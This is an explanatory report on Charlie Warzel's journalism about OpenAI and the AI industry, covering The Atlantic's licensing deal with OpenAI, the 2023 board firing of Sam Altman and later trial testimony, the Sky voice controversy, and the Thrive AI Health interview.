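# Charlie Warzel's reporting and commentary on OpenAI and the AI industry

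## Who Charlie Warzel is and how he covers AI

Charlie Warzel is an American journalist who covers technology for The Atlantic. He writes its newsletter *Galaxy Brain* and hosts a weekly podcast of the same name. AI became one of his main subjects after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. His best-known article on AI is "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" (November 2023), which he wrote with the reporter Karen Hao about the split behind the firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. By then Warzel had covered social media companies for about ten years, and he has since asked much the same questions of AI companies.

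### From social media to AI

Warzel started as a producer at NBC News and a technology writer at the trade magazine Adweek, according to Scribe Publications' author page, *Charlie Warzel*. He then became a senior technology writer at BuzzFeed News, where he covered the largest platforms, disinformation and information warfare. Penguin Random House's biography, *Charlie Warzel*, lists a 2019 Mirror Award from his time there, a prize for reporting on the media industry.

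In 2019 he moved to the opinion section of The New York Times and became lead writer of its Privacy Project, a series on what companies and governments do with personal data. He co-wrote the project's "One Nation Tracked", a seven-part investigation of smartphone location tracking that made him a finalist for the 2020 Livingston Award for National Reporting. He also wrote *Out of Office* (2021), a book about remote work, with his partner, the journalist Anne Helen Petersen. According to PRH Speakers' *Charlie Warzel*, the book argues that the pandemic taught lessons about work which could bring lasting benefits to employees and employers, beyond long commutes and packed schedules.

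Attention is a theme throughout this work. In a 2021 Nieman Reports interview that covered topics from the attention economy to the QAnon conspiracy theory, Warzel said he was interested in "attention as a skeleton key for understanding". A reporter with that interest asks who controls what people see, what a company collects about them and how it benefits.

He asks the same things about AI. In spring 2024, for an episode of The Atlantic's *Radio Atlantic*, he and the host Hanna Rosin cloned their own voices and tried the copies on a live audience; the programme's notes describe him as following AI with "a mix of fascination and fear". The demonstration was much more about what happens when a copied voice can fool a relative or a voter than about how the software produces the voice. This focus is typical of him. Readers can learn a good deal from Warzel about the incentives of AI companies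 and how their products affect public life, but they need other writers to find out how a model works or how well it does a given task.

Readers need some vocabulary to follow Warzel. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of human work. A large language model is a generative AI system that learns to predict text; ChatGPT, its rival Claude and Elon Musk's Grok all run on such models. A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

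Warzel tends to treat AGI and existential risk as claims made by people in the industry, and he is more interested in why they make them than in whether they are right. In his essay *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, he writes that "we are told" AGI will emerge and then either turbocharge humanity or destroy it. In the same passage, he describes language models as systems that have "devoured the total creative output of humankind". The first thing he notes about the technology is what it took, which reflects his background as a privacy reporter.

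### *Galaxy Brain*

Warzel launched the newsletter in April 2021 on Substack, a platform where writers sell subscriptions directly to readers, when he left the Times. Esposito had interviewed him about newsletters and platforms on 27 March, during his last days at the paper. That November, The Atlantic made him a contributing writer and took on the newsletter as a product for subscribers. It later hired him as a staff writer to cover technology, including online extremism and the industry's "most powerful platforms and players", according to *The Atlantic announces hire of Charlie Warzel as staff writer*, an announcement in Editor & Publisher. In it, his editor, Paul Bisceglio, praised his ability to "cut through the Silicon Valley hype".

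The Atlantic's podcast *Galaxy Brain* began on Friday 14 November 2025 with the YouTube creator Hank Green as its guest. Warzel promised "No slop, bots, or spam", according to MediaPost's *'The Atlantic' Starts Podcast To Make Sense Of The 'Online Firehose'*. (AI slop is cheap AI-generated text, images or video that people publish in bulk with little care for truth or quality.) Warzel talks with a guest for a little under an hour, on video as well as audio. The twentieth episode came out on 27 March 2026, nineteen weeks after the first, so he had not missed a week.

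The show often covers AI, but its broader subject is an internet that, as The Atlantic puts it in the podcast's feed, "has warped public life". Of nine episodes from its first year, four deal mainly with AI, including one on autonomous weapons and one on the beliefs of the people who build the technology. The other five include conversations about sports and Netflix. Nine episodes are too few to establish an exact share, but they suggest that between a third and a half of the show is about AI. The mix also suggests that Warzel sees AI as the latest of several forces acting on attention and shared belief.

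### Three kinds of work

Warzel's output on AI differs a good deal in how he made it, and the method decides how much weight a claim can carry.

Some of his coverage relies on people inside companies who spoke on condition of anonymity. "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" is the main example. Such reporting can establish events that no outsider saw, such as a dispute between two teams or a decision that a company never announced. But readers have to trust the sources without knowing how many people confirmed a detail or what those people stood to gain, and employees who talk to reporters during a crisis are seldom representative of the staff. The best check on such an account is later evidence from documents, sworn testimony or named witnesses.

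Cases and on-record interviews are easier to verify because anyone can examine a company's conduct in a public dispute or an executive's words in an interview with Warzel. His articles on Grok and his interview with Altman are examples. They show what a product did or what an executive was willing to promise at the time, but they don't establish whether the case was typical of the company or whether the executive believed the promise.

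In his essays and podcast conversations, Warzel mostly interprets facts that others have gathered. An essay can explain those facts well or name something readers had half noticed, but it adds little evidence of its own. It is best judged by whether its reasoning holds and whether events bear out its predictions. The podcast is harder to assess because many of the boldest claims come from the guest.

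A single article can mix these methods. In June 2024 Warzel wrote about the contracts that OpenAI was signing with news publishers, including one it had just signed with his own employer. After private conversations with executives who had negotiated with OpenAI, he "was left with the sense" that it cared less about training data than about live access to news sites for its coming search tools, according to the excerpt in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). That impression has held up fairly well, as OpenAI launched search inside ChatGPT that October.

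### The Atlantic's partnership with OpenAI

The Atlantic and OpenAI announced their partnership on 29 May 2024. The magazine's articles would appear in ChatGPT's answers with attribution and a link, and its product team would get "privileged access" to OpenAI's technology, partly for an experimental website called Atlantic Labs, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024). Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the contract also allowed OpenAI to train its models on the magazine's archive. Neither side disclosed the price. A week earlier, OpenAI had struck a deal with News Corp, a much larger publisher, for a reported $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*.

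Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive and a former editor-in-chief of Wired, gave more detail that July in The Verge's *Why The Atlantic signed a deal with OpenAI* (2024). The training licence ran for two years, so it lapsed around the end of May 2026 unless the companies extended it. Thompson said that OpenAI would have to destroy its copies of the articles when the licence ended and sign a new agreement before it trained later models on them. OpenAI also gave the magazine credits to spend on its software, received permission to include Atlantic articles in a future search product, and agreed to take feedback on problems such as how ChatGPT linked to news sites. Thompson called the money from the deal material to The Atlantic's revenue in 2024 and 2025 and warned against counting on it after that.

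Thompson said he had considered suing instead, as The New York Times had done, but decided against it. He also argued that his deal would help the Times. In fair use cases, American courts consider the harm to the market for the original work, and a publisher can more easily prove that such a market exists once AI companies are paying for licences. His interviewer, Nilay Patel, disclosed that he had a conflict of interest too, since Vox Media, which owns The Verge, had signed with OpenAI on the same day.

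The Atlantic discloses the partnership in parentheses within its articles about OpenAI. Beres (2024) wrote about the deal in *A Devil's Bargain With OpenAI* on the day it was announced. He wrote that the editorial team does not report to Thompson and that "corporate partnerships have no influence on stories, including this one". He also quoted Thompson as saying that the newsroom would do nothing differently because of the deal and would "publish the same stories".

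The staff were unhappy all the same. The Atlantic Union (2024) said the next day that its members were "deeply troubled by the opaque agreement" and had learned of it largely from outside sources. They demanded the terms and a meeting with management. Harrison Dupré's *The Atlantic's Staff Is Furious About Its Deal With OpenAI* describes a letter that Atlantic journalists sent later that year to Thompson and the editor-in-chief, Jeffrey Goldberg. The journalists complained that ChatGPT was hallucinating links to partner publications, including The Atlantic, and sending readers to sites that had summarised Atlantic reporting instead of to the magazine. They also objected that OpenAI had demanded reporters' notes from the Times in the lawsuit. They wanted a say, through collective bargaining, in how AI affected their work.

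Thompson continued to defend the deal, but showed little warmth towards the industry. In October 2025 he told Molloy, in *Running on AI*, that AI companies had taken publishers' data in violation of their terms of service and "lied about it", and that he preferred OpenAI because it had at least paid The Atlantic and given it a say on search. On 11 September 2026, in Channels with Peter Kafka's *The Atlantic's CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*, he discussed what the deal had and had not delivered, and why publishers may need to earn money from a web that bots and agents increasingly run. By then The Atlantic was profitable and had 1.6 million subscribers, up from just over one million when it signed, so it had less reason to fear losing OpenAI's money.

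There is no public evidence that the partnership has changed Warzel's coverage. His article on OpenAI's publisher contracts appeared nine days after The Atlantic announced its own. Around the same time, the magazine ran *OpenAI Is Just Facebook Now*, about current and former employees who had signed a public letter saying leading AI companies could not be trusted. Warzel criticized OpenAI both before and after the deal. The union did not allege in its statement that management had interfered with a story, and Harrison Dupré reports no such allegation in the later letter.

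The harshest outside criticism came from a competitor, Harper's Magazine (2024), which put The Atlantic's logo on its cover beneath those of Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple, and called The Atlantic "in effect, a subsidiary of Apple and a tool of OpenAI". The charge refers to the magazine's owner, Laurene Powell Jobs, who is the widow of Apple's co-founder, and to its contract with OpenAI. These ties are reasons to watch for bias, but to show it, Harper's would have needed an article that the deal had softened or stopped.

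Still, the safeguards have a gap. Goldberg, who approves the articles, answers to the board and not to Thompson, who signed the contract, but both men work under the same owner. If commercial pressure did exist, it would probably lead an editor to drop a story idea, and readers could not detect that from what the magazine printed.

The one conflict over AI between the business side and the newsroom to surface in 2026 concerned Thompson's interview show, "The Most Interesting Thing in AI". Tani (2026), in *CEO's podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic*, reported in October that the show had caused friction at the magazine. Thompson had secured Altman as a guest, and staff complained that such bookings undercut the newsroom's efforts, according to the passages that Owens (2026) quotes in *The Atlantic's CEO enters his influencer era*. Owens thought the arrangement harmless. The show is at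 least a practical nuisance for someone in Warzel's position, because Warzel now competes with his own chief executive for interviews with the people he covers.

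## Reporting from inside OpenAI during the 2023 board crisis

"Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" appeared on Sunday 19 November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and three days before he got his job back. Nobody outside the board knew why the directors had acted, but Hao and Warzel offered an explanation based on what employees had told them about the previous year. Several people at the centre of the dispute have since testified under oath, so readers can now check that explanation against their testimony.

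### A company under a nonprofit board

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever were among those who founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. They argued that AI could become the most powerful and perhaps most dangerous invention in history, and that a company building it might need an unusual structure. The board therefore had a duty to put humanity's safety before the company's success, according to the New Yorker passage in beSpacific's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*.

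The nonprofit could not raise enough money for the computing power that large models need, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that could take investment and pay investors a capped return. Microsoft became its main backer, with about $13 billion, much of it reportedly in computing power instead of cash. The nonprofit's board still controlled the company and could fire the chief executive without asking the investors.

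Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that this arrangement attracted some employees who came to build and sell products and others who came because they believed the nonprofit could, if it had to, "slam the brakes on the commercialization".

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The other three came from outside it and were Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outside members formed a majority.

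### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, four members of OpenAI's board removed Altman. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman quit. When people called the firing a coup, Sutskever answered that it was "the board doing its duty to the mission of the nonprofit", according to *OpenAI*, a log of the weekend by the blogger thezvi.

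Talks about bringing Altman back took up much of the weekend and failed. By the end of Sunday the board had installed a new interim chief, Emmett Shear, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Five hours later Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Read writes in *The interested normie's guide to OpenAI drama* that OpenAI's employees published a letter demanding that the board resign and Altman return, and that 90% of them, including Sutskever, had signed it by Monday afternoon.

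Negotiations reopened on Tuesday, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Columbia Journalism Review's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) pointed out that Altman's victory was not complete, since neither he nor Brockman returned to the board and the new directors agreed to an investigation of the firing.

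### What "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" reported

Hao and Warzel drew on interviews with ten current and former employees. Hao had covered AI for MIT Technology Review and was already researching a book about OpenAI, so she probably brought many of the inside sources. The Atlantic would not sign its contract with OpenAI for another six months.

The article traced the crisis to the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The launch was so quiet that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had happened. A few who did know bet on how many people would try the product in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to the passage that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted. Brockman announced a million users within five days. After that, one source told the reporters, OpenAI "could no longer make a case for being an idealistic research lab", because it had customers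 to serve.

The article gives concrete details of how the consequences affected employees. Managers moved members of an already small trust-and-safety staff from work on other kinds of abuse to one urgent problem. Some employees struggled with their mental health under the strain. Communication was so poor that people learned of a colleague's dismissal when that person's name disappeared from Slack, the office messaging system.

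OpenAI followed with GPT-4, a more capable model, in March 2023. The release upset the alignment team, which worked on getting models to follow instructions and avoid toxic or false output. Many of its members thought OpenAI had released the model and built it into other products too quickly, and that their own safety work on it fell short. A growing number also feared existential risk from later models.

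The article described Sutskever, the chief scientist, leading employees in a chant of "Feel the AGI" at a holiday party and burning a wooden effigy at a leadership retreat that represented an AI that did not share human aims. These two scenes were repeated more widely than anything else in the piece, and they made it easy to see him as the leader of a safety faction.

Hao and Warzel concluded from this that ChatGPT had sent OpenAI "in polar-opposite directions". The commercial faction saw its popularity as a reason to launch more products, while the safety-minded faction saw its millions of users, some of them abusive, as a reason to slow down. Altman and Brockman sided with the first group and Sutskever increasingly with the second, and the conflict ended in Altman's firing.

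The ten employees could confirm most of that story because they had worked through the launch and knew who was angry and about what. The directors' reasons for firing Altman were harder to confirm. Three of the four people who fired him were not employees, so at most one could have been among the ten sources. The reporters inferred the link between the factions and the vote.

On 22 November, Hao told Hendrix that "we have no idea, absolutely no idea" why the board had fired Altman. She said reporters knew the sequence of events but not whether Sutskever was a central player or "just the messenger".

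Readers still took the article as an explanation. Willison (2023) called it outstanding reporting and thought it strongly supported the theory that the firing came from a dispute over speed and safety. On the first weekend, anonymous sources had given Bloomberg much the same explanation as Hao and Warzel, according to Fortune (2023). Hendrix, however, suspected that OpenAI would benefit from the safety story whether or not it was true, since it made the company's products look "both powerful and fearsome".

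### "The Money Always Wins"

Warzel gave his verdict in "The Money Always Wins", an essay he published when Altman returned. In a passage quoted by Kottke, he called the outcome the "triumph of a Bay Area operator and dealmaker over OpenAI's charter". Most of his argument concerned Microsoft. Nadella had used the company's investment to reopen negotiations, and his job offer to Altman meant that Microsoft could hardly lose. Microsoft would keep its access to OpenAI's data and intellectual property if Altman went back, and might absorb most of OpenAI if he didn't. Altman would have Microsoft's backing either way.

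This has held up well as a forecast of who would control OpenAI. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 OpenAI converted its business into a for-profit company in which the nonprofit holds 26%, and all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said in 2026 that the nonprofit had given up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion. Both can be right, since the charity became very rich but lost much of its independence.

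The essay leaves out too much about the five days themselves. Money mattered to the staff as well as to Microsoft, and Hao later reported that some employees had feared losing the chance to sell shares worth millions. The directors also damaged their own case by refusing to explain it. Sutskever said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced, and that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board misjudged its staff so badly that it might have lost even if its opponents had had much less money.

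Hao and Warzel also argued in their joint article that a tiny group was deciding the future of a technology that would affect everyone. As Hao put it to Hendrix, 99.99% of people had "zero say". This argument doesn't depend on why the board acted, and the deposition supplied an example that neither reporter knew of at the time. On the weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors held a call with the leaders of its rival Anthropic about a proposal to merge the two companies and have Anthropic take over the leadership. Sutskever was unhappy about it, but the other directors were "a lot more supportive". The idea was quickly dropped because of practical obstacles. The public did not hear until later that this small group had discussed combining two of the leading AI companies.

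### The book and the memo

Hao returned to the crisis in her book *Empire of AI*, which The Atlantic excerpted in May 2025 under the title "What Really Happened When OpenAI Turned on Sam Altman". By then she had spoken to about 90 current and former OpenAI employees, according to Fortune (2025), compared with about ten for the 2023 article.

The excerpt is more specific about the board's reasons. The directors had found that Altman kept them in the dark on several matters, among them a violation of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve releases. In the passages that Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reproduces, Sutskever told three directors that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

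The excerpt also shows that Sutskever fits poorly in the cautious camp described in the 2023 article. He had begun to spend half his time on safety, and he told new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker before releasing AGI. Sources familiar with his thinking said he complained that Altman's behaviour ruined any chance of sound decisions about safety. But they said he also complained that it was slowing research down, which he would not have done if he had simply wanted OpenAI to go slower.

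In his deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo at the request of the outside directors. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. Sutskever thought the right response was to fire him. He sent the memo in a form that would disappear, and he kept it from Altman because he believed Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

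He said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman. That means he was considering it by mid-November 2022, about two weeks before ChatGPT came out. The memo also described quarrels with Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. ChatGPT therefore cannot have started the dispute. Hao had allowed for this in 2023, when she told Hendrix that OpenAI had always had drama and that ChatGPT "escalated" it, but the article's headline claim was that the weekend's events began with ChatGPT's launch.

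The memo has weaknesses as evidence. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever repeated her claim that Altman had lost an earlier job, at the start-up investor Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. She had heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked about it. He also did not speak to several of the people he named as witnesses. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Anyone who uses anonymous sources also risks relying on secondhand claims, but Hao and Warzel handled that risk better than Sutskever did, because their ten employees mostly described their own workplace.

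### Candour and safety

In spring 2026 the lawsuit went to trial in Oakland, California, and jurors heard from most of the main figures. Their testimony is strong evidence that the board fired Altman over candour and his resistance to oversight. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour that concerned "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She also testified that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Hao and Warzel had found that some safety staff missed the launch, but not that the directors missed it too, which would have been the more important story.

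McCauley said that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes Murati's testimony, in which she described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Murati doesn't fit neatly into the two-faction thesis, because she supplied much of the evidence against Altman but did not champion the safety teams. When Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Sutskever, complained to her that the team was not getting the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised, she told him to stop pressing because the promise had never been realistic. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this exchange in The New Yorker in April 2026, and *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the passage.

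The law firm WilmerHale had reached a similar view of the firing in March 2024, after an investigation that the new board commissioned. According to OpenAI's summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". These findings would be the best evidence against Hao and Warzel if OpenAI had published them in full. It released only a summary, which suited a company that wanted to reassure customers, and Farrow and Marantz found current and former employees who were shocked at how little it had disclosed.

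Altman denied the charge. He told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and put the firing down partly to "misunderstandings". "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. His accusers had interests of their own, since Sutskever and Murati now run rival companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the fight. But Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion when he testified, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported, so he stood to gain from the success of the company whose head he was criticising. All four also described the same habit, though they disagreed about much else. The dispute over ChatGPT's Sky voice in 2024 raised similar doubts about Altman in public.

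Safety still mattered, because some of the things the directors said Altman hid were about safety. Microsoft had released an early version of the software in India without a required safety review. Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman briefed the board for hours without mentioning the release, and that McCauley heard of it from an employee as she left the meeting. *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey also found that the board's distrust grew out of what Altman had told it about safety approvals, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. OpenAI's structure made the directors responsible for protecting humanity from the company's own products, but they could not do that if Altman misled them, because they depended on him to tell them what those products were. McCauley testified that the board's doubts about its oversight grew just as "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to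 get a lot higher". Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct did not help any grand goal, including the creation of safe AGI.

One of the examples is less certain than it seems. Musk's lawyer claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Sutskever had made a related accusation in his memo, but he said in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through review. The directors were also not united around safety. Sutskever thought an article in which Toner praised Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member, and at one point he supported asking her to leave.

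Later evidence supports Hao and Warzel's thesis as a description of OpenAI. Several safety researchers left in 2024, and Fortune (2024) partly blamed the company's troubles on a clash between its early researchers and hundreds of newer staff from product, sales and marketing. Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified that OpenAI had turned from research towards products before it dissolved her team. But the thesis was too simple as an explanation of the firing. The directors fired Altman because they did not believe him, and the safety fears that Hao and Warzel described help to explain why they thought that so serious.

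On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). Musk had asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure. His claim against Microsoft also failed, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the case was decided on the filing date, the jury never had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the directors were right about Altman.

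## Cases and interviews: the Sky voice, an AI health coach and Grok

Between 2024 and 2026, Warzel wrote about three cases in which he argued that an AI company's conduct reflected the character of its leaders.

### The Sky voice

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a model that people could talk to aloud. Many listeners thought that one of its voices, Sky, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson in *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI assistant. Altman, who had called it his favourite film about AI, posted the single word "her" that day.

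A week later Johansson disclosed that Altman had asked her the previous September to voice ChatGPT, and that she had refused. According to *Statement from Scarlett Johansson*, he told her she could help people feel comfortable with AI. He contacted her team again just before the launch, but OpenAI presented the product before the two could speak. NPR's *Scarlett Johansson says she is 'shocked, angered' over new ChatGPT voice* (2024) reported that her lawyers sent two letters asking how OpenAI had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky on 19 May. According to Fortune (2024), Altman said the voice belonged to someone else and "was never intended to resemble hers".

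In *OpenAI Just Gave Away the Entire Game*, published on 21 May, Warzel (2024) described the affair as a small version of how AI companies take everyone's work from the internet without asking, then imply that the superintelligence they are building is too important to wait for permission. He quoted a video in which Jeff Wu, an OpenAI engineer, called it "kind of deeply unfair" that a few people could build AI and take everyone's jobs, and added that nobody could stop them for now. Wu's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that AGI would make people very rich if the wealth was shared. Warzel called this "the unvarnished logic of OpenAI". Kokotajlo was an odd person to represent that logic, since he had left the company in April because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly.

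Warzel also quoted a technology executive who compared OpenAI's contracts with publishers to a hostage situation, because publishers expected AI companies to take their articles with or without a contract. Eight days later, Warzel's employer announced a contract with OpenAI.

He put the argument more simply in NPR's *Unpacking the OpenAI-Scarlett Johansson controversy* (2024), describing the industry's attitude as "we're going to do whatever we can, and you really can't stop us". He said the case had frightened people because Johansson was powerful and had said no, and they wondered what a company that ignored her would do to "little old me". When the host asked about the claim that China would build AGI if American companies didn't, Warzel called it "very convenient" for the companies and said that accepting it meant taking their word that they were close to building AGI.

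Most of the evidence about how OpenAI made Sky came out after his article. According to OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024), the casting call went out on 10 May 2023 and drew more than 400 submissions in under a week. The casting team picked 14 actors from these, and OpenAI chose five, who recorded in San Francisco in June and July. Altman first spoke to Johansson on 11 September, about becoming a sixth voice. Sky went live in ChatGPT on 25 September 2023.

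Warzel had written that OpenAI "debuted Sky two days later", meaning two days after Altman's second approach to Johansson in May 2024. But Sky had already been out for almost eight months, and its voice actress had recorded it before Altman first approached Johansson. Warzel's account of a company that asked, was refused and went ahead anyway depends on this mistaken order of events.

The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supported OpenAI with documents, recordings and interviews. The casting flier asked for non-union actors with warm, engaging voices who sounded between 25 and 45. The Sky actress's agent said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. Joanne Jang, who ran the voice project, said that Murati alone made the decisions and that Altman was travelling for much of the casting. OpenAI supplied the documents, and most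 of the witnesses had worked with the company, but the newspaper also listened to parts of the actress's first voice test, in which her natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

At NPR's request, a speech laboratory at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses. NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported that Johansson's voice was closer to Sky than 98% of them, and that the laboratory estimated the two had vocal tracts of identical length. But the laboratory's models often rated Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell as closer still. IT Brew's *Synthetic media expert finds no voice match* (2024) reported that a separate expert found no match. So the resemblance was real, but loose enough to have come about by chance if OpenAI was looking for warm, husky voices. Nobody has established whether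 Altman ever suggested Johansson to the casting team as a model.

The accusation of theft therefore fails on the evidence. Sky is also a poor example of the practice Warzel was attacking. OpenAI held auditions, explained the work to the actors, gave them a chance to withdraw and paid them, which is close to the opposite of scraping the web. His complaint about scraping is sound, but the support for it comes from the lawsuits by artists and publishers that he mentions in passing. He did hedge, writing that Johansson's claims would validate the suspicions about OpenAI "if true", but the headline did not, and the simpler story lasted. In August 2025, The Irish Times' *Karen Hao on AI tech bosses* (2025) still described the episode as Johansson's victory over a technology giant, without mentioning the casting records.

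Warzel's criticism of Altman holds up better. Altman invited the comparison with *Her* and then apologised only for poor communication. A lawyer who spoke to the Post thought Altman's post and the late approach to Johansson would both count against OpenAI in court, because the company would have to explain why it was still pursuing her if it had never wanted a voice like hers. OpenAI's first public explanation of how it chose the voices left out Altman's initial approach to her. The company added this detail on 22 May, two days after she had told the press about it.

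### Thrive AI Health

In July 2024 Warzel questioned Altman directly. Altman and Arianna Huffington, the founder of the Huffington Post, had just announced Thrive AI Health in an article for Time. The venture, backed by the OpenAI Startup Fund and Huffington's wellness company, Thrive Global, would build a "hyper-personalized AI health coach" that used people's medical and biometric data to advise them on sleep, food, exercise, stress and social connection. The founders compared it to the New Deal. In one example, they said it might suggest replacing a third afternoon soda with water and lemon.

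Warzel's *AI Has Become a Technology of Faith* (2024) centers on that interview. He doesn't normally write about vaporware (announced products that don't exist), but he wanted to hear how the two would defend this one.

Warzel began by saying he doubted that anyone but ChatGPT enthusiasts would confide in an AI health coach. Altman said he had been "positively surprised" by how much people were willing to tell a language model, including things they couldn't tell a friend. Huffington pointed to the billions of health searches on Google every day. Warzel found this willingness worrying, since insurers and data brokers would want the same information. Altman answered that the company would have to make clear what it stored and what it trained on, and that in OpenAI's experience people understood this "pretty well".

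Warzel then asked whether the product would be a watch app, a chatbot or a spoken assistant. Neither founder could tell him. Huffington said it would be "available through every possible mode", including workplace software such as Slack. That led Warzel to ask what would protect an employee whose company collected this data and used it against them. Altman offered no safeguard, but suggested that society might one day create an "AI privilege", like the confidentiality that covers talks with a doctor or a lawyer.

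This was a real idea, but it shifted the problem to legislators, and the product would have reached people's phones long before any law passed. In 2025, after a court in the New York Times lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, Altman again called for AI privilege. Warzel's fear that a company might not be able to keep its promises about stored conversations turned out to be reasonable.

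On hallucinations, the founders said models had improved and a coach trained on peer-reviewed research and limited to habits, not diagnoses, would give good advice. When asked about the New Deal, Huffington said the health system was broken and millions were suffering.

At the end of the interview, Warzel asked Huffington and Altman why people should trust them. Huffington said the coach would be personal enough to change behaviour in ways the present system could not. Altman said that improving health was one of a "handful of use cases" where AI could transform the world. Warzel wrote that both answers "sounded earnest enough to my ear". One reader complained online that the two had not answered the question and that Warzel should have followed up. The reader was right, because they had explained why the product would be useful but not why anyone should trust them with their medical records.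 About eight months earlier, Altman's board had fired him, saying he had not been candid. Warzel raised OpenAI's governance troubles in the article but does not report raising them with Altman.

Warzel's larger argument is that AI companies ask people to judge today's models partly by the promise of future ones. When a model makes things up, the companies present this as a flaw that the next version will fix. If it does, they treat the improvement as evidence for their grander promise, and if it doesn't, they move the date. Critics can never show that the promise has failed, because nobody said what would count as failure or when. Warzel called this the "greatest trick of a faith-based industry".

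The argument is strong against Thrive, which had no launch date and no described form, but weaker against the industry as a whole, because companies publish test scores and release models that people can try. Warzel concedes in the same article that many models had improved, though he adds that old and new problems kept appearing. Some of the industry's promises came with dates, and some of those promises came true. His own forecast was also hard to disprove, since he wrote that Thrive might be an empty shell with a famous board, a data breach waiting to happen, a small widget that sent recipes, or "AI's truly great app".

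Thrive AI Health looked most like the shell. In November 2024 TechCrunch's *Sam Altman and Arianna Huffington’s Thrive AI Health assistant* (2024) found a largely non-functional demo on the company's website, with a grammatical mistake in one of its suggested questions, and fewer than ten employees on LinkedIn. TechRadar's *The AI health coach from OpenAI and Arianna Huffington* described it as much the same as countless existing health apps. *Labcorp Partners with Thrive Global to Launch Thrive 5 Health Test* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Thrive Global was promoting a more ordinary product with the laboratory company Labcorp, a blood test for cholesterol particles, inflammation and blood sugar that came with small daily habits called Microsteps.

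A month before that, Huffington (2026) had returned to Time with *We Need a Cure for AI Health Hype*, which criticised AI executives for predicting an end to disease. AI could speed up drug discovery and "personalize nudges", she wrote, but it could not cure people while ignoring how they live. Huffington, who co-founded the company that Warzel had accused of hype, was now making part of his case. This was not a full reversal, because she had always said that behaviour mattered most.

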